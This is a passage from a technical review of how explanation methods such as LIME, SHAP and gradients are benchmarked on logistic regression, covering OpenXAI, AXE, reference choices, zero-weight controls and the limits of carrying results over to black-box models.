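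Users can turn the bins off, and LIME's coefficients are then close to the gradient.

### Each reference has its own winners

The next table gives the average rank correlation over A and B for each group of methods and each reference.

| Explanation | Compared with w_j | Compared with w_j x_j | Compared with w_j (x_j − r_j), r at the means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients without multiplication, LIME without bins | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
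| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients from zero | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| SHAP from the means, LIME with four bins | 0.75 | 0 | 1 |

None of these methods is wrong about the model, although LIME's scores are approximate. Each group of methods wins when the reference is the quantity it calculates. LIME and Integrated Gradients can each belong to either of two groups, depending on a software setting.

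### OpenXAI's results

In OpenXAI, the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all have an average rank correlation of 1.000 with the weights on all eight datasets. The other results are:

| Dataset | LIME | Gradient times input | SHAP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.973 | 0.895 | 0.868 | 0.008 |
| German Credit | 0.995 | 0.122 | −0.001 | 0.000 |
| HELOC | 0.946 | 0.291 | 0.291 | 0.002 |
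| Adult Income | 0.876 | 0.215 | 0.319 | 0.003 |
| COMPAS | 0.981 | 0.320 | 0.287 | 0.009 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.920 | −0.006 | −0.053 | −0.006 |
| Pima Indians Diabetes | 0.986 | −0.047 | −0.047 | −0.076 |
| Framingham Heart Study | 0.991 | 0.280 | 0.208 | −0.013 |

The three perfect scores follow from the algebra. They show that the software works, but they would be the same for any logistic regression.

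Gradient times input is the most informative column because the method involves no random sampling and its scores are exactly proportional to the model's contributions, w_j x_j. Its 0.291 on HELOC is therefore the average rank correlation between those contributions and the model's weights. Any method that calculated the contributions perfectly would get the same score, so SHAP's 0.291 is not evidence that it made mistakes. On Pima, perfect contributions would do no better than guessing.

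Weights and contributions rank features similarly when an instance's feature values are all about the same size. This probably explains the high scores on the synthetic data, where most of an instance's features are random noise around the same central value. In the real datasets, an instance often has one feature near the bottom of its range and another near the top.

LIME's scores are high because Agarwal and colleagues turned off its binning, but it still makes some errors. On HELOC, its feature agreement is 0.910 and its rank agreement is 0.682, so it usually finds the features with the largest weights but often puts some of them in the wrong order. LIME draws random samples and fits a straight line to a curved probability, and either could cause small errors that swap features with similar weights.

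### Two settings that match the reference

OpenXAI sets `multiply_by_inputs: False` for Integrated Gradients, which skips the multiplication by x_j − r_j, and `discretize_continuous: False` for LIME, which turns off the bins. Integrated Gradients as originally defined includes the multiplication, and Garreau and von Luxburg list the bins as LIME's default. Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless describe their settings as defaults that follow the guidelines of each method's authors.

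The first setting determines Integrated Gradients' rank. With the multiplication and a comparison point of zero, it would rank the features exactly as gradient times input does on every instance. Its score on HELOC would then fall from 1.000 to 0.291 with the same model, data and reference, taking it from a tie for first to a tie for last among the six methods.

Choosing these settings is reasonable for testing how well the methods recover slopes. But no setting makes gradient times input or SHAP return slopes, so the benchmark scores them against a quantity they don't estimate. Agarwal and colleagues write that these findings show how OpenXAI can help identify the limitations of existing methods, but for SHAP and gradient times input, the low scores mainly show that contributions differ from weights.

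### Which comparison point SHAP used

The published settings specify 500 samples for SHAP but no comparison point. The results suggest that the comparison point was zero, which is each feature's lowest value after min-max scaling.

One clue is that SHAP's scores closely follow those of gradient times input, which measures from zero. The gap between them is largest on German Credit, possibly because of ties. Gradient times input scores most columns there exactly zero, but SHAP estimates its scores from samples and may give these columns tiny nonzero scores in a random order.

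The signs are stronger evidence. On every dataset, SHAP's sign agreement is within 0.001 of its feature agreement, so when SHAP and the weights share a top feature, they almost always give it the same sign. This would happen with r at zero, where nonzero contributions have the same signs as the weights. With r at the means, the contribution of every feature below its mean would have the opposite sign from its weight, and sign agreement would be far lower.

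SHAP's scores in OpenXAI therefore apply only to contributions measured from the lowest values. In the example with A and B, agreement with the weights is 0.75 for contributions measured from the means and 0.25 for contributions measured from zero. SHAP could have scored higher or lower with a different r, but it would still have been measuring contributions.

### Why PGI and PGU do not confirm the result

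OpenXAI also includes two scores that don't use the weights as a reference. PGI adds random noise to the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures the average change in the predicted probability, so higher is better. PGU adds noise to the other features, so lower is better. Both average over different numbers of top features. The results for HELOC look like independent support for the ranking by w:

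| Method | PGI | PGU |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, LIME | 0.076 | 0.073 |
| Gradient times input | 0.046 | 0.096 |
| SHAP | 0.045 | 0.096 |
| Random | 0.039 | 0.098 |

On a logistic regression, however, PGI and PGU also reward large weights. Adding noise e_j to feature j changes the log odds by w_j e_j, whatever the feature's value was. If the noise is small and has the same standard deviation s for every feature, the average change in the probability is about

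0.8 × s × p(1 − p) × √(sum of w_j² over the features with noise)

The feature values affect this only through p(1 − p), which doesn't depend on which features get the noise. Choosing the features with the largest weights therefore gives the highest PGI and lowest PGU at every instance.

OpenXAI uses s = 0.1, a tenth of each feature's range. For instance A, with one top feature, the formula gives:

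| Feature ranked first | Reference that ranks it first | PGI | PGU |
|---|---|---|---|
| x_1 | weights | 0.032 | 0.018 |
| x_2 | contributions from zero | 0.016 | 0.033 |

The explanation that correctly identifies x_2 as A's largest contribution from zero does worse on both scores. Larger noise wouldn't improve its scores, because the probability always rises with the log odds, so features that make the log odds vary more also change the probability more on average.

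This argument is exact only for continuous features. For discrete features, OpenXAI changes the value with a probability of about 8% instead of adding noise. That may be why LIME slightly beats the gradient on Adult Income, with a PGI of 0.126 compared with 0.124.

Rawal and colleagues argue more generally that PGI and PGU may simply favour certain explanation methods. They consider tests that build a linear approximation from the explanation and measure how well it matches the model at artificial points around the instance. The best explanation is the one that minimises the test's error. If the points come from Gaussian noise and the test squares the errors, that explanation is LIME's, which becomes the gradient as the noise shrinks. If the test instead replaces feature values with their means and weights the results suitably, the best explanation is SHAP's.

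PGI doesn't quite fit this description, because it uses an explanation only to choose which features get noise and never builds a linear approximation. So Rawal and colleagues' derivation doesn't prove their claim about PGI. For logistic regression, the formula above leads to the same conclusion more directly.

Which method does best can depend on how the test changes the features. In Chen and colleagues' loan experiment, replacing features with their means favoured interventional SHAP. Choosing how to change the features has much the same effect as choosing a reference.

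OpenXAI's stability scores have a similar bias. They penalise an explanation for changing when the instance changes slightly. w never changes, but a feature's contribution should change when its value does. On the synthetic data, the score for stability relative to the model's output (lower is better) is −0.70 for Integrated Gradients, 0.85 for the gradient and 2.82 for gradient times input.

### Forty datasets with contributions as the reference

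Rahnama and colleagues used contributions as the reference on 40 public datasets, 20 for classification and 20 for regression. They standardised the numerical features, gave each category its own column and usually held back 25% of the rows for testing. They then trained linear regressions on the regression datasets, and logistic regressions and naive Bayes models on the classification datasets.

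They tested LIME, SHAP and local permutation importance (LPI), which replaces a feature's value with values from other rows and averages the change in the output. LIME and SHAP each used 5,000 samples per instance. The SHAP software was KernelSHAP, which switches sets of features between their actual values and comparison values, and estimates the SHAP values by fitting a linear regression to the resulting outputs. The average rank correlations, ignoring signs, were:

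| Model | LIME | SHAP | LPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.885 | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| Logistic regression | 0.258 | 0.212 | 0.237 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.137 | 0.228 | 0.115 |

Rahnama and colleagues wanted average scores above 0.7, with 0.5 as the minimum. LIME and SHAP both scored above 0.7 on all 20 regression datasets, where the lowest score was LIME's 0.747. With logistic regression, LIME reached 0.7 on five of the 20 datasets and SHAP on four. On the Audit dataset, the best score was LIME's 0.075, although the model was 99% accurate. Rahnama and colleagues conclude that people can't currently trust these explanations of classification models in high-stakes decisions.

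The paper interprets the Audit result, an average rank correlation of 0.075, as meaning that even the best method found the correct ranking for fewer than 10% of instances. But a rank correlation is not a percentage of correct rankings. The same average could come from many near-perfect explanations and a similar number of nearly reversed ones, and the paper reports that scores often varied widely within a dataset.

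### Scaling and similarity measures

Neither LIME nor SHAP clearly wins on logistic regression. LIME leads by only 0.046 in the main results, while each method's scores have a standard deviation of about 0.4 across datasets. A statistical test showed no significant difference between the three methods on either classification model.

The choice of scaling can also reverse the ranking of the explanation methods, as in the group's 2021 experiment. In the paper's discussion of scaling, SHAP ranks above LIME on logistic regression with every scaling method except min-max. That doesn't match the main results, where LIME ranks higher with standardised features.

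The winner can also change with the similarity measure. On linear regression, SHAP came first by every measure, but with a measure based on Euclidean distance, all three methods scored close together and LPI came ahead of LIME. On the classification models, the best-scoring method often differed between measures.

The paper's own example of this effect doesn't work, however. It compares two explanations with the reference (0.32, 0.20, 0.42):

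| Explanation | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.21, 0.10, 0.32) | 0.18 | 0.99 | 1 |
| (0.21, 0.30, 0.12) | 0.33 | 0.82 | −1 |

According to Rahnama and colleagues, distance and cosine similarity favour the second explanation. In fact, all three measures favour the first. (The paper prints the second distance as 0.28, which would not change the result.)

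### Why did logistic regression score so much lower?

Rahnama and colleagues write in their methods section that they made every method explain the log odds. If so, explaining logistic regression was the same kind of problem as explaining linear regression. Both outputs are a constant plus a weighted sum of the features, and LIME and SHAP use nothing from the model but its outputs, so something other than the type of model must have caused the gap.

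The published scores contain a strong clue. Splitting the classification datasets by the kinds of features they contain gives these averages for logistic regression:

| Datasets | Number | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only numerical features | 6 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Some categorical features | 14 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Almost all of LIME's failure comes from the datasets with categorical features. On the numerical datasets, its average is close to the 0.885 it scores on linear regression. LIME's default bins round each feature value, which would produce scores a little below 1.

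An average of 0.01 is what two unrelated rankings would produce. Different comparison points could explain part of this. A category that doesn't apply to an instance contributes nothing when measured from zero but can contribute something when measured from the mean. Even so, categories that do apply should tend to rank high in both lists. In an experiment on artificial data, Rahnama and colleagues also turned more and more of 40 numerical features into categories, and LIME's and SHAP's scores fell only slightly. A fault in the set-up, such as the two lists having their columns in different orders, is therefore a plausible cause.

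SHAP's scores on the numerical datasets need a different explanation. With standardised features, SHAP with the feature means as its baseline should have scored 1 on every two-class dataset with only numerical features. It scored 0.900 on Banknote, 0.871 on Breast Cancer, 0.863 on Pima, 0.461 on Haberman and 0.223 on Spambase.

The choice of r is a better explanation for the result on Haberman than sampling error. The group's 2021 results suggested that SHAP was measuring from the medians, and the later study may have used the same set-up. Sampling error can't explain the result because Haberman has only three features, and 5,000 samples are more than enough to try all eight possible sets of known features.

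Rahnama and colleagues instead attribute the low scores on the HR and Titanic datasets to models that predict poorly. But an explanation can match an inaccurate model. LIME scores 0.695 on the Haberman model, which is only 66% accurate.

The paper's conclusion suggests that LIME and SHAP may have failed because they use linear models to explain predicted probabilities, but the methods section says they explain the log odds. This would also be a weak reason for SHAP's failure, because its scores for the probability and for the log odds are in nearly the same order when r is a single point. Another possible reason given is that logistic regression has a more complex decision boundary than linear regression, but the boundary in logistic regression is a straight line or the equivalent in more dimensions.

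Still, the effect of sample size makes it harder to rule out that the methods explained probabilities. On linear regression, SHAP's scores stayed the same at every sample size, as they should when the output is an exact sum. On logistic regression, LIME's and SHAP's scores generally improved up to 5,000 samples, then fell sharply at 7,000 on the Donor and Loan datasets. If SHAP was explaining the log odds, more samples should have made little difference there too, unless the software was also shrinking or dropping some of the attributions.

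According to the instructions published with Rahnama's public code, a single script, `get_all_explanations.py`, produces both the explanations and the reference scores for the classification models. Reading that script would be the most direct way to find out which output the methods explained, which comparison point SHAP used and whether the columns were in the same order.

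## Controls and tests that do not rest on one reference

A high score against one reference can mean that a method explains each instance well, or only that it measures the same quantity as the reference. A few controls can distinguish these possibilities without new data or models. Researchers can also avoid choosing a reference by checking a fact on which all the references agree or by using a test that doesn't involve reference scores.

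### Four controls

An evaluator who already has explanations for a test set can add these steps:

1. Score a method that returns the same attribution for every instance.
2. Score a method that returns random attributions.
3. Shuffle each method's explanations among the instances and score them again.
4. Report all the results against both the weights and a contribution reference.

The table shows average rank correlations for instances A and B of the example model. The constant method always returns (2, −1, 0.5). The contributions are centred on the means, and the last row gives expected values.

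| Explanation | Weights | Weights, shuffled | Contributions | Contributions, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for every instance | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| SHAP from the means | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Shuffling explanations between instances can't change a score against the weights, because every instance has the same reference. It does lower SHAP's score against the contributions from 1 to 0.5, because each instance gets the wrong explanation. The remaining 0.5 comes from x_1 having the largest contribution in both instances.

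The constant method scores 0.75 against the contributions without using either instance. A score therefore has to exceed 0.75, not just zero, to be evidence that a method adapts to the instance.

Evaluators can also compute the constant attribution from each method's own scores rather than choose it themselves. They average the absolute value of each feature's score over the test set and use the result as the explanation for every instance. Averaging signed scores would let positive and negative contributions cancel. For SHAP on A and B, this gives (0.8, 0.2, 0.175), which also scores 0.75.

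OpenXAI's published results show how a constant method, one that returns the model's weights for every instance, would score against contributions measured from zero. The average rank correlation between the weights and these contributions, which is also the score of gradient times input, is −0.047 on Pima and 0.291 on HELOC, but 0.895 on the synthetic data. A method could reach 0.895 on the synthetic data while ignoring the instance, so that data is a poor test of whether explanations are local.

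The random control shows how much of a score could be due to chance. For d features without ties, a random explanation's rank correlation has a standard deviation of 1/√(d − 1). Averaging over n instances divides this by √n. Pima has eight features and about 154 test instances, so the average should stay within about 0.06 of zero in 95% of runs. OpenXAI's random baseline scored −0.076, slightly outside that range, so the random control is worth running many times rather than once.

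Together, the controls narrow down what a result means:

| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| High against the weights, no better than the constant method against contributions | The method measures slopes |
| High against contributions, much lower after shuffling | The method measures contributions and adapts to the instance |
| High against contributions, almost the same after shuffling | The features have nearly the same ranking in most instances |
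| Close to random against both | The method uses a different comparison point, or the columns are in the wrong order |
| Good feature agreement, sign agreement near zero | The explanation is for the other class |

If the software explains the predicted class, the evaluator should shuffle only among instances with the same prediction. Otherwise the signs alone could change the score.

Reporting both references also helps compare methods. Because the gradient and LIME without bins both measure slopes, a gap between them is better evidence of a difference in accuracy than a gap between the gradient and SHAP.

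### Features with zero weight

The weight and contribution references are both zero for any feature that the model does not use. If w_j is zero, then w_j x_j and w_j (x_j − r_j) are also zero for every instance and every comparison point, so the correct score is zero whether the method measures slopes or contributions.

An L1 penalty often produces weights of exactly zero. A researcher can also add a column after training and have the software drop it before computing the prediction. Adding a column of random numbers before training is less reliable, because it usually gets a small nonzero weight.

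One score for this test is the share of an explanation's total absolute attribution that goes to zero-weight features. The gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients all give these features exactly zero. So does interventional SHAP if the software computes it exactly, because changing a zero-weight feature never changes the model's output. In the formula that Garreau and von Luxburg derived for LIME with its default bins, the feature's weight w_j multiplies the whole attribution, so LIME's attribution to a zero-weight feature approaches zero as the number of samples grows. Rerunning LIME with different random seeds shows whether a small nonzero attribution is only sampling error.

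Passing this test is a minimum requirement. A method that always returns w passes, and so does one that gives every feature a score of zero. A method can also pass while overlooking features the model uses. Garreau and Luxburg (2020) showed in *Explaining the Explainer* that even on a linear function, where LIME's coefficients are proportional to the gradient, poor parameter choices can make LIME miss important features.

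### The recovery test in the LIME paper

The product-review experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether explanations missed features that the model used. Each collection had 1,600 training reviews and 400 test reviews, and the models' features were words. Each explanation could name up to ten words and was scored by recall, the fraction of the words used by the model that the explanation named.

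LIME's recall of more than 90% in 2016 came from explanations based on 15,000 samples. Ribeiro and colleagues compared LIME with a random choice of words and two other methods. One, based on the work of Baehrens and colleagues, fitted a smooth approximation to the whole classifier and took its gradient, and its recall was low overall. The other, a greedy method, removed the most influential words until the prediction changed. It did about as well as the gradient method on logistic regression but much worse on decision trees, where removing one word often changes nothing.

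The correct answer in this test varied between reviews, unlike the weight vector. A logistic regression uses a word in a review if the word occurs there and has a nonzero weight. The models' ten-word limit also applied to each review separately. The model's name in the released code, *lime experiments*, is "l1logreg", which suggests that an L1 penalty made it sparse.

LIME's high recall also fits this reading. For text, LIME only deletes words from the review, so its explanation can't include a word that isn't there. LIME could hardly have recovered more than 90% of the correct words if many of them were absent.

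The correct set matches the nonzero entries of w_j x_j. Because different reviews contain different words, a constant list of ten words would do badly, and shuffling the explanations would lower the score.

However, recall doesn't penalise extra words. If the model uses four words in a review, an explanation that names those four and six that the model ignores still has a recall of 100%. Ten words chosen at random from a review with 50 different words would have an average recall of 20%. The zero-weight test does penalise an explanation for crediting words the model ignores, though not for missing words the model uses.

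### Features that matter only elsewhere

In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2025) argue that SHAP and LIME can give importance to irrelevant features even when the features are independent and the calculation is exact. Their principle is that a feature should get no importance if it neither influences the output nor has a statistical relationship with features that do. One of their examples is a feature with a zero coefficient in a linear model.

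The models on which they find failures are not linear, though. The simplest has six independent features, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. Its output is x_1 + x_2 if x_6 is zero or less, and x_3 + x_4 if x_6 is positive. It never uses x_5. Their value function gives these SHAP values for one instance with a negative x_6:

| Feature | Value | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| x_1 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| x_2 | 0.1 | 0.075 |
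| x_3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| x_4 | −0.9 | −0.225 |
| x_5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| x_6 | −0.5 | 0.1 |

The output is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, yet the two largest scores belong to x_3 and x_4, which are not in that sum. In half the orders that SHAP averages over, x_3 comes before x_6. At that point x_6 has a 50% chance of being positive, so learning x_3 changes the expected output by half of x_3's value. The average over all orders is a quarter of x_3's value, or 0.2.

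Whether this is a mistake depends on the comparison. SHAP here compares the instance with the whole dataset, including the half where x_3 matters. If it compared the instance with another one that has a negative x_6, x_3 and x_4 would both get zero. The only feature the model ignores everywhere is x_5, which gets zero in either case, so SHAP passes the zero-weight test here.

The problem can't occur in the log odds of a logistic regression. Amoukou and Brunel derive a general SHAP formula for piecewise linear models. With only one piece, it reduces to the weight times the feature's distance from its mean, which is the centred contribution.

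They also tested this model by leaving x_6 out of the rankings and checking whether the top two features were the two in use. Over 50 runs, the top two were right 41% of the time for SHAP, 53% for LIME and 97% for their own method, R-LOCO. R-LOCO measures how much worse the predictions become without each feature, groups instances with similar results and gives every instance its group's average.

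SHAP's 41% is much lower than the theory predicts. Exact SHAP values are three quarters of the feature's value for the two features in use and one quarter for the two that are not, so the features in use should fill about 80% of the top two places. SHAP scored about the same as a random ranking of the five features, which would get 40%, so something other than the effect in the formula probably lowered its score.

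### SHAP with correlated features

Conditional SHAP can fail the zero-weight test on a logistic regression because it gives credit to zero-weight features that help predict the features the model uses. More samples won't fix this. The earlier example had two equal features, but an imperfect correlation is enough to cause the failure.

Suppose the log odds are 2x_1, and x_2 has a weight of zero. Both features are standard normal, with a correlation of 0.6. If only x_2 is known, the expected value of x_1 is 0.6x_2, so the expected log odds are 1.2x_2. If x_1 is already known, learning x_2 doesn't change the log odds. Averaging over the two orders in which the features can be learned gives x_2 a score of 0.6x_2 and leaves 2x_1 − 0.6x_2 for x_1.

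For an instance with x_1 = 0.2 and x_2 = 1.5, the scores are −0.5 for x_1 and 0.9 for x_2, so x_2 ranks first even though the model ignores it. Interventional SHAP would give 0.4 for x_1 and 0 for x_2.

This doesn't violate Amoukou and Brunel's principle, which allows credit for features related to the ones in use. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge et al., 2026) identifies the treatment of dependent features and the treatment of interactions as the two main reasons why explanation methods disagree. The log odds of a logistic regression contain no interactions unless someone adds them as features, so dependence matters more here.

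Adding two ignored columns to the data separates this behaviour from a genuine error. One column contains random numbers, and the other is a noisy copy of an important feature.

| Score of the random column | Score of the noisy copy | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | The method describes what the model computes |
| Zero | Not zero | The method gives credit for correlations in the data |
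| Not zero | Either | The method has too few samples, or the software has a fault |

### AXE, a test without reference scores

Rawal and colleagues proposed AXE, which asks how well an explanation's top features predict the model's output. It works as follows:

1. Choose a number of features, n, and a number of neighbours, k.
2. For each instance, take the n features with the largest absolute scores in its explanation.
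3. Using only those features, find the k nearest rows in the dataset.
4. Predict the instance's class from the model's predictions for those rows.
5. Report how often this matches the model's actual prediction.

AXE never uses the true labels or the model's weights, and it doesn't run the model on artificial inputs. As with K in OpenXAI's scores, a researcher can repeat the test for every n and report the area under the curve. The printed algorithm searches the whole dataset, including the instance itself. A researcher should exclude that instance, because with k = 1 the search could return it and recover its own prediction.

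The example model shows which explanations score higher under AXE. Suppose its features are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a third instance, C, has values (0.5, 0.1, 0.9) and log odds of 0.35. The table gives the share of rows matching an instance on one feature that also have its predicted class.

| Instance | Prediction | Same x_1 | Same x_2 | Same x_3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
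| A | negative | 100% | 67.5% | 52.5% |
| B | positive | 96% | 52.5% | 30% |
| C | positive | 25% | 57.5% | 47.5% |

With n = 1 and many neighbours, AXE recovers the right class if the share is above 50%. An explanation that ranks x_1 first therefore succeeds for A and B. It fails for C because C's x_1 is exactly average, and most rows with an average x_1 get a negative prediction. An explanation that ranks x_2 first succeeds for C.

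The weights rank x_1 first for C, but C's mean-centred contributions are (0, 0.4, 0.2), which rank x_2 first. So although AXE has no reference scores, it isn't neutral between slopes and contributions. In this example it favours the mean-centred contributions that SHAP returns.

### AXE's results

Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on logistic regressions and neural networks for German Credit, COMPAS, Adult Income and HELOC. They compared the six methods in OpenXAI and a random baseline, using 1, 3, 5 and 9 neighbours. Results were broadly similar across all four neighbour counts. The published scores for logistic regression are standardised, so they don't show how often the neighbours recovered the model's predictions.

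They also argue that a good test should clearly separate random explanations from real ones, and that none of the earlier scores does so reliably. When the weights are the reference, much of the failure occurs because contributions needn't resemble the weights, so even a correct SHAP explanation can score no better than a random one.

In one example, four explanations of a single prediction by a neural network trained on the Pima data were scored using four features and five neighbours. SHAP scored 1.0, Integrated Gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and the gradient 0.4. A difference of 0.2 corresponds to just one neighbour, so these scores are weak evidence of how the methods compare in general.

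The strongest evidence for AXE comes from models built to fool LIME and SHAP. Their predictions depend on a protected feature such as race or sex for realistic inputs, but on a harmless feature for the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP generates, so the explanation hides the discrimination. Rawal and colleagues built ten such models on three datasets and scored explanations that named either the protected feature or a harmless one.

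AXE ranked the correct explanation above the false one for all ten models, while PGI failed to do so on three and PGU on seven. AXE gave the correct explanations scores between 0.955 and 1.000, and the false ones between 0.680 and 0.765. It has an advantage in this experiment because it uses only real rows, where the models' behavior is not disguised. The task is also easy for AXE because a single feature determines nearly every prediction.

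A false explanation can score well above 0.5 on AXE simply because the classes are unbalanced. If 75% of the model's predictions are negative, always guessing "negative" is right 75% of the time. The score of a column of random numbers would be a better baseline than 0.5.

### Ignored features that predict the output

AXE rewards features that predict the output, so a feature the model ignores could score well if it is correlated with one the model uses. Rawal and colleagues did not check this by adding a close copy of a used feature, but the size of the effect is easy to calculate.

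Suppose a model's prediction depends only on whether x_1 is above its mean, and x_1 and x_2 are normally distributed with correlation c. With many rows and neighbours, an explanation that puts x_2 first gets an AXE score, at n = 1, of

1/2 + arcsin(c)/π

| Correlation | AXE score with x_2 first |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 70% |
| 0.8 | 80% |
| 0.95 | 90% |

The correct explanation would score close to 100%, so AXE would still rank it higher, but by a shrinking margin. If x_2 were an exact copy, the two explanations would tie.

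AXE can rank a feature that the model does not use above every feature that it does. Suppose a loan model adds an applicant's mortgage and card payments and predicts default if the sum is above average. The data also contain a column for total payments, which the model does not use. If the two payments are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, either one alone recovers about 75% of the predictions, while the total recovers nearly all of them.

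With n = 1, AXE therefore favours an explanation that the zero-weight test would mark as wrong because it names the ignored column. The objection is correct if the purpose is to find which columns the model uses. But Rawal and colleagues designed AXE around user studies suggesting that explanations are useful when they help people predict a model's behaviour. Total payments is the most useful single number for predicting that behaviour.

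### Models with nearly the same predictions

A Rashomon set is a group of models that perform similarly but may work differently inside. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) apply AXE's principles to such models, using the results from the ten deceptive models as evidence. They argue that explanations should show when two models reach similar predictions in different ways, and that comparing explanations with the weights can hide these differences.

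Their example of two models with weights (0.7, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.3) illustrates their earlier objection that the agreement scores ignore the size of the weights.

AXE has the same limitation, because it uses only the order of an explanation's scores. It also ignores their signs, so reversing every sign wouldn't change the result. The only information AXE uses from the model is its predictions, so if two models make the same prediction for every row, any given explanation gets the same AXE score for both, even if the models use different features.

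In the loan example, one model has weights of (1, 1, 0) for mortgage, card and total payments, and the other has weights of (0, 0, 1). With the same intercept, they give every real applicant the same log odds. The explanation (0, 0, 1) is correct for the second model, but for the first it highlights only a feature with zero weight. AXE gives the explanation a nearly perfect score for both models, while the cosine similarity between the explanation and the weights is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

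## What a result on logistic regression says about other models

Researchers test LIME and SHAP on logistic regression mainly to learn how far to trust them on models that people can't interpret directly, but it isn't clear that the results apply to those models.

### The blame problem

The blame problem is that an explanation's bad score may be caused by the model rather than the explanation. Akhavan Rahnama illustrates this with a photograph of a bird. A neural network classifies it correctly, and LIME gives high importance scores to the bird's body. A tester covers the body, the network still predicts a bird, and the tester concludes that LIME was wrong. But the network may have made an unreliable prediction because the altered image was strange.

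Other tests add a little noise to an instance and check whether the explanation stays almost the same. But the model's behaviour can change sharply near a decision boundary, and a correct explanation then has to change too. Some researchers remove features and retrain the model so that it is no longer tested on unfamiliar data, but the retrained model may not work like the original.

These tests don't establish what the model did with the original instance. With a logistic regression, the tester reads this from the model, which avoids the blame problem. The weights can still be the wrong reference, because a correct list of contributions can disagree with them.

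The approach also has a drawback, which Akhavan Rahnama acknowledges. The methods are meant to explain black boxes, and accuracy on a readable model doesn't establish accuracy on a black box. Each type of model also needs its own definition of the reference. AXE avoids both problems because a researcher can run it directly on the model of interest.

### Does failure carry over?

In *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (2021), Carmichael and Scheirer tested explanation methods on models whose feature contributions can be read from the model itself. They write that such a test can identify poor methods but can't prove a method faithful for all models. In a later version, *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (2023), they add that a method that does badly on these models shouldn't be expected to do well on black boxes.

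This is sound as an argument against a method that is supposed to work on every model, since one failure refutes the claim. It is weaker as a prediction about a particular network. Carmichael and Scheirer's results on HELOC, the home-equity data that OpenXAI also uses, show how badly the prediction can go wrong:

| Test on HELOC | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression: rank correlation with the weights (higher is better) | 0.946 | 0.291 |
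| Generalised additive model: cosine distance from its contributions (lower is better) | 0.949 | 0.003 |
| Additive neural network: cosine distance from its contributions (lower is better) | 0.193 | 0.001 |

A generalised additive model, or GAM, adds up one curve per feature. Cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity, so 0 is perfect and 1 means the two lists point in unrelated directions. Rejecting SHAP because of the first row would have meant rejecting the better method in the other two. SHAP did better in those rows because the reference changed from slopes to contributions, not because SHAP itself improved on the richer models.

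LIME also did much worse on the GAM than on the neural network, so a simpler model isn't always easier to explain. In the 40-dataset study by Rahnama and colleagues, results didn't even carry over from linear regression to logistic regression.

OpenXAI (Agarwal et al.) reports the same score for logistic regressions and neural networks, which allows a comparison between them. The score, PGI, is the change in prediction after adding noise to top-ranked features. The next table rescales the results so that random explanations get 0% and the gradient gets 100%. The figures for logistic regression are rough because the published scores have only three decimals.

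| Dataset | Method | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pima | Gradient times input | 25% | 90% |
| Pima | SHAP | 25% | 55% |
| Framingham | Gradient times input | 24% | 76% |
| Framingham | SHAP | 24% | 62% |

The gradient still scores higher than both methods on the networks, but by a much smaller margin. These results show that a method can be close to random on a logistic regression and far from random on a network trained on the same data. They don't show which explanations were correct, because PGI favours features with steep slopes.

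### What a perfect score leaves open

The gradient's perfect agreement with the weights is no better as a guide. Suppose that a curved model has two features between 0 and 1, spread evenly and independently:

log odds = 4(x_1 − 0.5)² + x_2

The slope for x_1 is −3.2 at 0.1, zero at 0.5 and 3.2 at 0.9. Several methods that would all return the weights of a logistic regression now disagree. For an instance with x_1 = 0.9, they give:

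| Method | Score for x_1 | Score for x_2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.2 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients from zero, without multiplication | −0.4 | 1 |
| LIME without bins, very narrow neighbourhood | about 3.2 | about 1 |
| LIME without bins, whole range weighted equally | about 0 | about 1 |

The gradient is the slope at the instance, while Integrated Gradients averages the slopes between 0 and 0.9, most of which are small or negative. LIME's result depends on the width of its neighbourhood. A test on the log odds of a logistic regression can't help anyone choose that width, because the slope is the same in every neighbourhood.

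OpenXAI's stability scores show a similar change on real data. On the Pima logistic regression, the score relative to the model's output is −2.04 for the gradient and 2.75 for gradient times input, on a logarithmic scale where lower is more stable. On the neural network, the scores are 8.42 and 8.72, a difference well within the standard errors of about 1. The gradient's advantage came from the linearity of the logistic regression, which the network lacks.

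### Fixing the answer before training

Synthetic data let researchers test explanations of models they can't interpret directly. They decide which features determine the label, generate the data, train any model and compare explanations of the model with those features.

However, the model may not follow the recipe. Agarwal and colleagues credit this objection to *When Comparing to Ground Truth Is Wrong*, a 2021 paper on graph neural networks by Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, and illustrate it with labels that depend only on features A and B. If A is correlated with C, and B with D, a model could predict accurately from C and D. A correct explanation of that model would name C and D and would therefore fail the test, which is another case of the blame problem.

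Agarwal and colleagues designed SynthGauss, the generator behind OpenXAI's synthetic dataset, to prevent this. By default, it generates ten clusters of points with 20 features, and each cluster has its own ground truth. Every feature has a 25% chance of influencing the labels in a cluster, so about five features matter in each cluster, and the generator draws their weights at random between −1 and 1.

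Agarwal and colleagues give a proof that the most accurate possible model will follow these answers if the features are independent and the clusters are far apart. The proof is of limited use for the models they trained. It doesn't cover a model that falls short of the highest possible accuracy, as the neural network does at 90.32%. The logistic regression, which is right 81.76% of the time, has a single weight vector, so it can't follow ten different rules.

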